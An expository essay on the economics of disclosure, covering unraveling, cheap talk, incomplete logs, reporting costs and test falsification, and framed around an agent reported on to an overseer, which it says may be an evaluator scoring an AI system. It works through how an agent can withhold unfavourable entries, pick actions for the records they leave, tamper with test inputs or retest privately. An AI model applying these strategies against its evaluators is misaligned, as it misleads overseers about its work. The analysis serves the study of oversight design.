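# Optimizing against an overseer who only sees what gets reported

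## An agent, an overseer and an incomplete event log

In economics, a disclosure problem arises when one party knows how good its own work or product is, another party does not, and the informed party chooses what to show. A seller describing a furnace to a buyer is in this position, and so is a manager reporting progress to shareholders. The problem gets harder when the informed party also chooses what work to do, since it can pick work that will look good. Gaps in the record make it harder still, because a missing report may mean that something went wrong or only that nobody wrote anything down.

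The agent does the work and may report on it. The overseer, which economists also call the observer, receiver or decision maker, rates the work and sees only the reports. The agent draws its reports from an event log, which is incomplete when some events leave no entry. Silence is the absence of a report, either because the log has no entry or because the agent withheld one. The overseer may be a stock market, a voter, a safety inspector or, in machine learning, an evaluator that scores an AI system's work.

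Take an agent that does a maintenance job on a machine overnight. The quality of the job is a number x from 0 to 100, and it will show over the following months in how well the machine runs. In the morning the overseer rates the job from whatever entries the agent passes on. The rating is b, the quality that the overseer expects given those entries. The agent's payoff is

αx + (1 − α)b,

where α, the weight on the true outcome, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent cares only about real quality, and at α = 0 only about the rating. At α = 0.3, a job of quality 50 that the overseer believes to be an 80 earns the agent 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71. The same job with an accurate rating earns 50.

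Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) use this payoff in *Disclosure and Choice*, which models agents who choose projects and then what to reveal about them. One of their examples is a manager who cares about both the firm's current stock price and its eventual profits. Another is a politician who faces an election before the results of a policy are known. Both have a reason to influence their rating because they are rated before the outcome is known.

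### Where the agent can influence the belief

The agent chooses which job to do. A full overhaul and a quick patch differ in average quality, in how much their results vary and in the log entries they are likely to leave. Only average quality matters to the machine's owner, but an agent that cares about b has a reason to weigh all three.

The agent can also affect what gets recorded, for example by skipping a test, leaving a sensor off or forgetting a form. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described one such omission in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025). In January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737-9 shortly after takeoff. During manufacture, Boeing workers had removed the plug's four bolts and opened it to reach some rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have specified the inspections needed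 afterwards. Nobody created the record or inspected the closed plug, and the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight. An overseer therefore has to allow for gaps in the log that nobody intended.

Finally, the agent decides which entries to pass on. Drug trials offer a rare chance to measure this step, because companies must register in advance any trial they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the regulator's files include trials that never appeared in a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* compares the two records for 105 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 appeared positive because the articles left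 out unfavorable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. A doctor who read all 77 published trials would have counted 62 (81%) as positive, while the FDA considered only 50% of the 105 trials positive. The counts alone do not show whether sponsors held back the unpublished results or journals rejected them.

These forms of influence leave different traces. An audit can find a withheld entry because the entry still exists, but the log contains no record of an event that never entered it. When the agent has chosen its action because of the entries it would leave, the log may be complete and every entry in it true.

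### Talk and proof

Suppose the agent leaves a note in the morning that reads "the job went well". The note takes no effort to write, and the agent could have written it after any job. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Now suppose the agent forwards a time-stamped reading from a pressure gauge that it cannot alter. The agent can withhold this reading but cannot forge a good one after a bad job, which makes the reading verifiable evidence. *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) defines the difference formally by the messages open to the agent, which are the same whatever the truth is in cheap talk but depend on the truth when information is verifiable. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives an everyday example of verifiable information, the audited financial statement that a firm shows to investors.

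Talk alone cannot help the maintenance agent. By morning x is fixed, so the agent can gain only by raising b, and it wants a higher b whether the job went well or badly. If "excellent" earned a better rating than "adequate", the agent would write "excellent" after every job, and the overseer would learn nothing from it. So every note the agent ever writes must lead to the same rating. A larger weight on the true outcome does not change this, because the note comes too late to affect the outcome.

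Cheap talk does carry information in other settings. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender and a receiver whose interests partly overlap. The sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges can be finer when the two parties' interests are closer. Talk can also be informative when quality has more than one dimension. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller with two goods can credibly say which is better because either answer serves the seller equally well, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Neither possibility exists when a job's quality is a single number and the agent always wants the overseer to rate it higher.

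Much real reporting falls between talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats the two as ends of a scale. In the middle are people who can misreport, but only with some effort or risk, such as a manager who spends time manipulating the numbers or a taxpayer who risks an audit. In Kartik's model, almost everyone in this position exaggerates, and the overseer discounts what they say accordingly. The assumption that the agent cannot forge entries is therefore an idealization that fits a sealed gauge better than a checklist filled in by hand.

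### What to believe when nothing arrives

Suppose that half of all maintenance jobs are good, with quality 80, and half are poor, with quality 20. The evidence probability q, the chance that a job leaves an entry the agent can show, is 1/2 for both kinds of job. The agent forwards an entry that shows 80 and withholds one that shows 20. For one job, the overseer receives no entry.

The overseer can work out what to think with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends in *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) for reasoning from effects back to causes, it reads

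P(good | silence) = P(good) × P(silence | good) / [P(good) × P(silence | good) + P(poor) × P(silence | poor)].

The agent is silent after half of its good jobs, because the log holds no entry, and after all of its poor ones, because it withholds any entry. By the formula, the probability that a job was good given silence is (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. In a hundred nights, that is 25 good jobs followed by silence and 50 poor ones. The belief after silence, x̂, is therefore 1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 20 = 40. If the agent forwarded every entry, silence would be equally likely after a good job and a poor one, and x̂ would be 50.

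Current work on paying experts for information centers on the same ambiguity. In *Brave New Data* (2026), an agent searches for evidence that it can withhold but not fabricate, so silence may mean either that the search failed or that the agent withheld what it found.

The overseer's belief depends on what the agent does with its entries, which in turn depends on what the overseer will believe. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a combination of mutually consistent strategies and beliefs. Wolitzky's definition for games of this type has three conditions. Whatever the agent has learned, its choice must be the best one given how the overseer responds. The overseer's response must be the best one given its belief. And after every message that the agent's actual strategy sometimes produces, the belief must follow from that strategy by Bayes'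 rule.

The maintenance example passes. An agent with an 80 to show reports it, because it would be rated 80 for reporting and 40 for staying silent. An agent with a 20 to show stays silent, because reporting would get it only 20 instead of 40. Given this behavior, Bayes' rule gives the overseer's rating of 40 for silence. Bayes' rule does not determine what the overseer should believe after something that never happens in equilibrium, such as a report of 20. That causes problems in many games, but not in this one, because an entry that shows 20 proves that the quality is 20.

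### Right on average, and still a bad result

An overseer who knows the agent's strategy can still be wrong on any given morning. When nothing is reported, the overseer gives a rating of 40, which is 40 points too low for a good job and 20 points too high for a poor one. These errors cancel on average because unreported poor jobs are twice as common as unreported good ones. A quarter of all jobs get a correct rating of 80 and the rest get 40, so the average rating is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50, which equals the average quality.

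This holds generally, by a theorem called the law of iterated expectations:

E[b] = E[x],

where E stands for the average over all the nights that could occur. To see why, sort the nights by what the overseer receives. Within each group the belief b equals the average quality of the jobs in that group, since that is how the overseer forms it. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its frequency, then gives the average quality of all jobs. Ben-Porath and colleagues use the law to find the belief after silence without going through Bayes' rule case by case. In the maintenance example, 50 = 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × x̂ gives x̂ = 40 at once.

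The law depends on the overseer knowing both that the agent withholds bad entries and the true value of q. A naive overseer, who treats every silence as an innocent gap in the log, would rate silent jobs at 50 and give an average rating of 57.5. An overseer who knows that the agent withholds bad entries but believes that q is 0.2, when it is really 0.5, would set x̂ at about 47 and overrate the work by 5 points on average.

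Where the law holds, the agent's average payoff is αE[x] + (1 − α)E[b] = E[x], the average true quality of its work. The agent gains nothing on average by withholding bad entries, because the overseer already allows for this. This may seem to imply that the agent should choose the first best, the action with the highest expected quality.

That does not follow, because the law applies to the action the overseer expects. The overseer never sees the action, so x̂, the overseer's belief after silence, stays the same if the agent switches to a different one. With x̂ fixed, the agent can gain by choosing an action with a lower average if it produces more entries worth showing, because the agent can stay silent about the failures. In equilibrium the overseer foresees the switch and lowers x̂, so the agent ends up with worse work and a correspondingly worse average rating. Ben-Porath and colleagues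 show that the agent's choice is inefficient in general and that the agent would be better off with no control over disclosure.

Economists had already described this kind of trap. Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that managers who care about their stock price will not sacrifice the long term, since inflated earnings are unlikely to fool the market systematically. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) accepted that premise but argued that such managers would sacrifice the long term anyway. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by spending less on client service, and investors see the earnings but not how the managers got them. Investors expect some inflation and subtract it, so if a manager stopped inflating earnings, they would undervalue the firm.

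The loss can be large. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, a manager will sell a tenth of their shares at the current price, and the market puts a weight of 0.1 on the latest earnings when it forecasts future ones. By Stein's formula, the manager turns down any investment hidden from the market if it returns less than about 34%, even though any investment returning more than 10% would be worth making. The market's forecasts are still correct on average.

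Unlike Stein's managers, the maintenance agent has entries it can hold back. When does the agent benefit from choosing actions or tests for the log entries they are likely to leave? And when does suspicion of silence protect the overseer? In the maintenance example, suspicion lowered a silent agent's rating by only ten points, and the poor results stayed hidden. Under other conditions, suspicion can build on itself until every agent except the worst prefers to report, which economists call unraveling.

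## Unraveling: why silence can reveal the worst

The agent could hide poor maintenance jobs by staying silent because half of the good jobs left no entry either. Now suppose that every job leaves an entry (q = 1) and the agent decides only whether to forward it. Quality is 0, 30, 60 or 90, each equally likely. By morning the agent can change only its rating, so it compares the rating for reporting, which equals the true quality, with x̂, the rating for silence.

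If the agent stayed silent after every job, the overseer would expect the average quality, 45. An agent with a 60 or a 90 would then do better to report. Only agents with a 0 or a 30 would still stay silent, so x̂ falls to 15. Now an agent with a 30 gains by reporting too, and x̂ falls to 0. An agent with a 0 gets the same rating whether it reports or not, and either way the overseer knows the quality of every job.

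Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller, who knows the number, may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The buyer has to understand the seller's motives, but needs neither experience with this seller nor a rival seller to turn to. It is fairly obvious that good sellers will set themselves apart under competition, but Grossman thought it remarkable that a monopolist would reveal everything as well.

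### Two proofs

The argument does not depend on there being only four qualities. Let quality take any value from 0 to 100, with no gaps in the range. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that in equilibrium x̂ is above 0. The agent reports any quality above x̂ and withholds any quality below it, so Bayes' rule requires

x̂ = E[x | x < x̂].

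But the average of numbers that are all below x̂ is also below x̂, so no positive x̂ satisfies the equation. If all qualities are equally likely, for instance, the right-hand side is x̂/2, which equals x̂ only at zero. In the only equilibrium, x̂ = 0 and the agent reports every quality above 0.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a different proof, which also covers vague reports such as "at least 60". The agent can always report x exactly, so whatever it reports must earn a rating of at least x. Hence b ≥ x for every job. By the law of iterated expectations, E[b] = E[x], so if some jobs were rated above their true quality, others would have to be rated below it. None are, so b = x for every job. An agent can be overrated only if a better one is underrated, and the better one would show its evidence instead.

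In this equilibrium, the overseer assumes that anything the agent withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

Grossman concluded that if reporting is free, a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. A disclosure law may even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions may bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. Grossman urged "extreme caution" in extending this conclusion to cases where reporting is costly.

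### What the proofs assume

The result rests on six premises. A small change to the maintenance example is enough to break each of them.

- The agent certainly has evidence. If some jobs leave no entry, an agent with a 0 can pass for one of them. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few overseers can do.
- Reporting is free. If a report costs the agent the equivalent of 20 rating points, an agent with a 30 nets 10 by reporting and gets 15 by staying silent, so unraveling stops there.
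- Nobody can forge an entry. If the agent could produce a reading of 90 after any job, it would always do so, and the overseer would rate that reading at 45.
- The agent always gains from a higher belief, and the overseer knows this. Suppose the overseer only passes or fails jobs, and passes those with an expected quality of at least 40. If the agent always stays silent, the overseer expects 45 and passes every job, so the agent has no reason to report even a 90.
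- The overseer draws the inference. A naive overseer who rates every silence at 45 gives that rating to an agent with a 0 or a 30.
- Quality is fixed before the reporting choice. Suppose the overseer expects a patch that always yields 50, and therefore rates silence at 50. An agent that secretly gambles on a job with a 40% chance of 90 and a 60% chance of 0 can report the 90 and hide the 0. Its average rating is 66, while its average quality is 36.

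The pass-or-fail case has a second equilibrium. If the overseer treats silence as a 0 and fails it, an agent with a 60 or a 90 reports and passes, and the other jobs fail. Both equilibria are consistent with Bayes' rule. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies games like this, in which the overseer has a limited number of responses. Full revelation is among the best equilibria for the overseer, but the agent may do better in others. A coarse rating scale can therefore remove the pressure to report, even when every entry is genuine and free to send.

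An overseer's limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. Suppose the log holds five independent gauge readings and the overseer has time for two. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the agent sends the two highest, and the overseer, though as skeptical as before, learns only that the other three are no higher than the lower of those two.

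### When the agent can forge entries

Forgery can be costly. Carmakers have installed "defeat devices", software that lowers a vehicle's emissions only during testing. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask what test an overseer should use when the agent can secretly alter the test's inputs and larger alterations cost more. The overseer announces the test in advance and then approves or rejects, while the agent wants approval regardless of the truth.

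Suppose job quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the overseer wants to pass jobs of 60 or better. Each point the agent adds to the gauge reading cancels 5% of the benefit it gets from a pass (lowering the reading cancels less), so it will add up to 20 points to get one. If the pass mark is 60, jobs as low as 40 will pass. The overseer can correct this by raising the mark to 80. An agent with a job of 60 or better can still reach it by adding at most 20 points, while an agent with a worse job would lose more by tampering than it would gain from the pass. The overseer then passes exactly the right jobs, although an agent with a job of 70 has to tamper to get the pass it deserves. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best tests must induce it.

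When tampering is cheaper, a higher mark is no longer enough. At 2% a point, an agent with a job of 50 can afford to reach even a reading of 100. The best test then demands a reading of 100 for a certain pass, but gives some lower readings a chance of passing. That chance is just large enough that an agent with a bad job does not bother to tamper. Applying their formula to this example gives the following chances of a pass:

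| Cost of tampering, per point | Reading that earns the best chance | Job of 60 or better | Job of 55 | Job of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the value of a pass | 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Nothing | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the agent can adjust the gauge freely, so the readings carry no more information about quality than a note saying that the job went well, which is none. The overseer falls back on the average quality of 50, which is below 60, and rejects everything.

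The overseer has to know what tampering costs. With the mark at 80, if tampering actually costs 4% a point instead of 5%, jobs as low as 55 would pass, and if it costs 10%, good jobs below 70 would fail. The problem is harder when some agents are better at tampering than others and the overseer cannot tell which. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes two studies of this case, one by Frankel and Kartik and one by Ball, in which a score reflects both the agent's real quality and its skill at gaming the score.

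Detecting tampering also helps. If the overseer can see how much the agent has altered the reading, it can discount the result accordingly, which makes tampering less worthwhile. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection is most valuable when tampering takes little effort. When tampering takes none, detection is the only way for the overseer to learn anything from the test.

An agent can also get around unverifiable entries by guaranteeing the outcome. One of Grossman's examples is a lawyer who cannot prove their skill but can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. A version of unraveling applies here too. In Grossman's model, buyers dislike risk and can easily check whether a product has broken down. They suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty, so every seller offers one. The buyer never learns the product's quality, but doesn't need to with a full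 warranty. This works only if the seller can pay and the buyer cannot cause the breakdown.

### When the agent does not know what the overseer wants

Some facts please one overseer and displease another. Suppose the log entry shows whether the agent replaced none, half or all of the machine's parts, with each equally likely. A cautious overseer rates these 0, 50 and 100, while a thrifty one rates them 100, 50 and 0. The agent thinks the two overseers are equally likely to read the log.

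If an agent that replaced everything or nothing reports, it has an equal chance of being rated 0 or 100. Suppose it stays silent in both cases and reports only when it replaced half. Both overseers then infer from silence that it replaced either everything or nothing, but they cannot tell which, so both rate it 50. An agent that dislikes risk prefers a certain 50 to an equal chance of 0 or 100, so it has no reason to report. The extreme results therefore stay hidden even though the overseers interpret silence correctly.

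*Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) describes this mechanism, which requires an agent that dislikes risk and doesn't know how its audience will react. An agent that did not mind risk would care only about its average rating, and unraveling would proceed from the entry with the highest average down to the one with the lowest. An agent that knew its audience would face no risk in disclosing. The more the agent dislikes risk, the less it discloses. If the audience dislikes risk, the agent discloses more, because silence leaves the audience uncertain about what it is getting.

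Bond and Zeng apply the model to firms whose disclosures reach investors, regulators and unions at once. In *Silence is Safest*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters may admire a high income, while others may accept a low income as the reason for a low tax bill.

Their evidence for the pattern is suggestive at best. They cite one study that found top business schools the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and another that found the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them. But few diners probably prefer a dirty kitchen. The restaurant study's title refers to "countersignaling", a different explanation in which the best stay silent because they have less need to prove themselves. Silence at the top is also only half of what the model predicts,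 since the lowest-ranked should be silent for the same reason.

### When the overseer can use the knowledge against the agent

A log entry may show that the agent finished a ten-hour job in three hours. The entry proves that the agent is good, but it may also lead the overseer to allow only three hours next time, so the agent may prefer that the overseer not know how good it is.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study a general form of this problem. Their leading example is a buyer who can prove their value for a product before a monopolist sets the price. A buyer who proves a value of 90 will pay 90 and gain nothing. In the Grossman and Milgrom setting, any group that stays silent includes someone who would do better by coming forward. Here that incentive is missing, because nobody strictly gains from being fully known.

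Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the product costs nothing to make. If the buyer reveals nothing, the seller's best price is 50, which gives the buyer an average gain of 12.5 and the seller average earnings of 25. Now suppose a buyer whose value is below 50 proves only that it is below 50, while a buyer with a higher value stays silent. The seller charges 25 with this proof and 50 without it. The buyer's average gain rises to about 15.6 and the seller's earnings to about 31. In this equilibrium the seller can infer a high value from silence, and partial disclosure makes both sides better off.

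Full revelation is also possible. If the seller assumes the highest value consistent with any vague statement, the buyer can do no better than prove the exact value. The seller then earns 50 on average and the buyer gains nothing. Complete silence is also an equilibrium, because an equally suspicious seller would respond to any partial proof with a price that leaves the buyer no better off.

Ali and colleagues prove that this variety is typical. Suppose a rule fixed in advance determined what the overseer learns. Under their assumptions, any pair of average payoffs that such a rule could produce also arises, at least approximately, in some equilibrium of the disclosure game. One assumption is that the agent never strictly gains from being fully known. Another is that every statement the agent can make is consistent with some type that nobody else would want to be mistaken for, such as the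 buyer with the highest value. The third is a technical condition on how the overseer's best response varies with its belief. The result also needs many possible types, none of them too common.

The theorem therefore permits anything from full revelation to none, depending on how the overseer interprets statements that the agent does not normally make. This matters for genetic testing. A 2008 US law bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that if people could volunteer their results, unraveling would force everyone to do so. In Ali and colleagues' model, where a single insurer sets the terms, such pressure is possible but not inevitable. Some equilibria leave the insured better off than if they could disclose nothing, and others worse off.

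## Incomplete logs and costly reports: when silence has an innocent explanation

Unraveling requires the overseer to know that the agent has an entry and can show it at no cost. In practice, managers withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they would withhold information such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's answers is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad one can pretend to have none. Jung and Kwon (1988) worked out how much bad news managers can withhold this way.

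### How much hides among the gaps

Let job quality be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and let every job leave an entry with probability q, whatever its quality. The agent reports any quality above x̂, the rating for silence, and withholds the rest. Silence then has two sources. With probability 1 − q the log has no entry, and these jobs average 50. With probability q × x̂/100 the agent has an entry and withholds it, and these jobs average x̂/2. The rating for silence has to equal the average over both:

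x̂ = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (x̂/100) × (x̂/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (x̂/100)].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

x̂² = (1 − q)(100 − x̂)²,

and taking square roots gives

x̂ = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

The share of jobs that end in silence also has a simple form, √(1 − q).

| Evidence probability q | Rating for silence x̂ | Jobs that end in silence | Jobs with a withheld entry |
|---|---|---|---|
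| 0 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Because of the square root, x̂ falls more slowly than the number of gaps in the log. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.99% removes 99 of every 100 remaining gaps but lowers x̂ only from 9 to 1, and some hiding continues until coverage is complete.

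The last column is less intuitive. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the agent hides a narrower range of qualities but withholds more entries, because more of the poor jobs produce an entry that it can withhold. An auditor who counted withheld entries could wrongly conclude that the agent had become less honest when the log had improved.

Better coverage also makes the remaining gaps more harmful to agents who did nothing wrong. A job of quality 90 with no log entry gets a rating of 41 when q is 0.5 and 9 when q is 0.99.

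The equilibrium rating for silence, x̂, is the lowest that any withholding policy could produce, a result that Smith credits to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). At q = 0.5, the rating would be 43 if the agent withheld only qualities below 20, and 42.5 if it withheld everything below 60. In equilibrium it is 41.4. Adding a job to the silent group lowers the group's average only if the job is worse than that average, and a self-interested agent withholds exactly those jobs.

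This model fits best when the overseer has reason to doubt that evidence exists. Smith thinks it suits drug development, where outsiders do not know when trial results arrive. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings.

### When reporting costs something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) had already offered another innocent explanation, that reporting may be expensive. The agent may have to pay someone to verify the entry, or the entry may help a competitor. In his survey *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) considers the risk from competitors the most convincing kind of cost.

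Suppose that every job leaves an entry and that a report costs the agent the equivalent of c rating points. The agent reports when x − c is at least x̂, so the lowest quality it reports, T, equals x̂ + c. The silent jobs are then those from 0 to T, which average T/2. This gives

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c and x̂ = c.

With a reporting cost of 20, the agent reports only jobs that score above 40, and it gets a 20 when it stays silent. With a cost of 50 or more, it reports nothing, because even a perfect job would net no more than the 50 it gets for staying silent.

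Unlike gaps in the log, reporting costs leave the agent worse off on average. By the law of iterated expectations, its average rating is 50 whatever it reports, so averaged over its possible types, it gains nothing from reporting. When each report costs 20 points, the agent reports 60% of its jobs and loses an average of 12 points a night. Smith notes that a firm in this position would rather commit never to disclose.

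Small gaps in the log do more harm than small reporting costs. If a report costs one point, the agent withholds only jobs below 2, but if the log misses one job in a hundred, the agent withholds everything below 9. More variable work also reduces the silent share when reports are costly, but not when the log has gaps. If quality ranged from 0 to 200 and a report still cost 20 points, the agent would report everything above 40, so the silent share would fall from 40% to 20%. With gaps, the silent share would stay at √(1 − q).

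How the cost varies with quality also matters. Suppose a report costs a fifth of the quality it shows, so that a job of 100 still costs 20 points to report but a job of 10 costs only 2. In any group of silent jobs from 0 to T, the best would net 0.8T by reporting, while the group's average is 0.5T. The best job therefore always leaves the group, and no job of positive quality stays silent, despite the cost. Verrecchia also finds full disclosure in a model where the cost comes from a rival, which produces more when it learns that demand is strong. The firm discloses everything, although before it knew the news it would have preferred to commit to disclosing nothing.

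### One condition for both cases

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat gaps and costs as the same thing. In their model the cost of a report is random, and only the agent knows what it turned out to be. A fixed cost is the special case in which it always takes the same value. An incomplete log is the case in which reporting is free with probability q and infinitely expensive otherwise. In every case the rating for silence solves

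x̂ = E[x | x − c < x̂].

In their model, if 0 is the worst possible quality, an equilibrium with full disclosure (unraveling) exists if and only if x − c is at least 0 with probability 1. Reporting must never leave the agent worse off than if the overseer assumed its job was the worst possible. A flat cost of 20 violates this condition, because a job of 10 would net −10, while a cost of one fifth of the quality satisfies it. An incomplete log violates it whenever q is below 1.

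Passing the test does not guarantee full disclosure, because an equilibrium with some silence may also exist. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the players would then settle on the equilibrium with the highest rating for silence. An agent could propose that the overseer give silence a higher rating, and the average quality of the agents who gained would justify that rating. If they are right, full disclosure is a safe prediction only when it is the only equilibrium.

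If quality has no lower limit, a reporting cost may not keep any agent silent. Suppose that, however bad a job is, the jobs worse than it are worse by ten points on average. In any group of bad jobs that went unreported, the best one would then be rated ten points below its true quality, so its agent would report it at any cost up to ten points. A cost of five points would therefore keep no one silent. Bertomeu and colleagues use an example of this kind to correct the common claim that any disclosure cost leads to some withholding.

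Many real logs have gaps and also take effort to report from. If q is 0.75 and a report costs 10 points, the agent reports only jobs above 44, compared with 33 for the gaps alone and 20 for the cost alone. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) also combines the two, in a model where quality is unbounded. In that model, an equilibrium with some withholding exists whenever there is any chance of a gap, whatever the cost.

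An agent with an empty log has one way to prove that it has nothing to report. Suppose it publicly wastes the equivalent of 50 rating points, and the overseer responds by rating it 50. An agent with a 30 or an 80 to show would rather report it, since wasting 50 points to be rated 50 leaves it with nothing. The overseer can then give a 0 to anyone who neither reports nor wastes the points. Bertomeu and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium and that it reveals everything the agent knows. But the agent with an empty log nets 0, whereas ordinary silence at q = 0.5 would have earned it 41.

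Evidence from company forecasts favors disclosure costs that vary. If the cost were fixed, or if information were simply missing some of the time, no manager should publish news below the threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues looked at 19,060 firm-years of data on managers' earnings forecasts and found plenty of bad news, although the average forecast was somewhat above what analysts expected. They estimate that the disclosure cost averages 1.8 times the standard deviation of actual earnings per share, and that the cost itself has a standard deviation of 4.0 in the same units.

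Taken literally, those numbers mean that disclosure has a negative cost about a third of the time, so the manager would gain from it even if the share price did not move. That is plausible, since Smith points out that managers may publish bad news to avoid lawsuits or build a reputation for candor. But "cost" then includes every motive the basic models leave out. The estimates also assume that the cost is unrelated to the news, and they change if it is related.

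### Several tests of one job

So far, a report has revealed quality exactly, and the overseer has had to be suspicious only of silence. Shin (1994) used a model to study reports that are true but incomplete. Jiang (2025) works through that model step by step in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides.

Suppose a job's quality is 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. Each level above 0 has a pressure test, which a job passes if its quality is at least that high. Each test leaves an entry with probability 1/2. In the equilibrium Shin describes, the agent forwards every pass and withholds every failure, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy".

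Suppose the best result the overseer receives is a pass at 40. The job's quality could be 40, 60, 80 or 100. A job of 60 would produce this report only if its pass at 60 went unlogged, which happens half the time. A job of 80 would need two missing passes, and a job of 100 would need three. The overseer should therefore weight the four qualities by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives a rating of about 55. A naive overseer who weighted them equally would give 70. The more reliably the tests log passes, the closer the rating should get to 40, because a better job would be more likely to have a better result to show.

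### Several jobs, and how many there were

Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, extended the approach to firms with many projects, and Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, restates the model. Each project succeeds with probability r, and the manager can prove each outcome with probability q. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If investors believed that the manager was showing everything, they would treat any missing project as an average one, and the manager would do better to drop the failures. When the manager does drop them, a missing project has succeeded with probability

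(r − qr) / (1 − qr).

Suppose half the maintenance jobs from the first section are good (80) and half are poor (20), with q = 1/2. The agent works ten nights and forwards four entries, all showing an 80. The overseer wants to rate the average quality of the work.

If the overseer knows there were ten jobs, it knows six are missing. As in the first section, each missing job has a 1/3 chance of being good and an expected quality of 40, so the rating for all ten is (4 × 80 + 6 × 40)/10 = 56.

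Now suppose the overseer knows only that the agent did either ten jobs or twenty, with equal probability. If the overseer knew it was twenty, four good entries would leave sixteen missing and the rating would be 48. By Bayes' rule, four good entries make twenty jobs slightly more likely than ten, so the rating comes to about 51.5. The overseer's uncertainty gains 3.5 points for an agent that did twenty jobs. An agent that did ten loses 4.5 points and can't prove that the other ten jobs never happened. An overseer who took the four entries for the whole record would give an 80. The same uncertainty lets an agent repeat a test in private until it passes.

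Numbering the entries, unlike counting the jobs, can reveal which entries the agent withheld. Suppose the log numbers each entry in order as it is made and skips no number for a job that leaves no entry. If the agent forwards entries 1, 3, 4 and 6, the overseer knows that the agent withheld entries 2 and 5, so both jobs were poor. The agent could still hide an entry 7, so the overseer also needs to know the last number issued. With that number, it can rate every withheld job at 20 and every unrecorded job at 50.

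| What the overseer knows besides the four good entries | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it takes them for the whole record | 80 |
| There were ten or twenty jobs | 51.5 |
| There were ten jobs | 56 |
| There were ten jobs, and the last entry is number 4 | 62 |
| There were ten jobs, and the last entry is number 6 | 56 |
| There were ten jobs, and the last entry is number 10 | 44 |

With numbered entries, withholding a poor result earns the agent the same 20 as reporting it. Half of its jobs still leave no entry, but the agent can no longer hide anything the log recorded, and it gets the benefit of the doubt for jobs that were innocently left out. This works only if the agent cannot alter the numbering, and it doesn't help if the agent can keep poor jobs from being recorded.

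An overseer may also be unsure of q. A long list of successes then suggests that the agent has evidence about more of its jobs than the overseer thought, which makes the unreported jobs look worse. Shin warns that reporting every success and hiding every failure may then no longer be an equilibrium.

### Early and late reports

In *Not Only What But also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012) find that an agent that reports late can seem less likely to be hiding something than one that reports promptly. In their model, an agent can receive up to two pieces of evidence about the same job, such as a pressure reading and a temperature reading. Each may arrive on the first day, on the second day or not at all, and the overseer cannot see when it arrived. The agent cares about its rating on both days. If it has reported only one reading by the end of the second day, the overseer rates it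 at least as highly for reporting that reading on the second day as for reporting it on the first.

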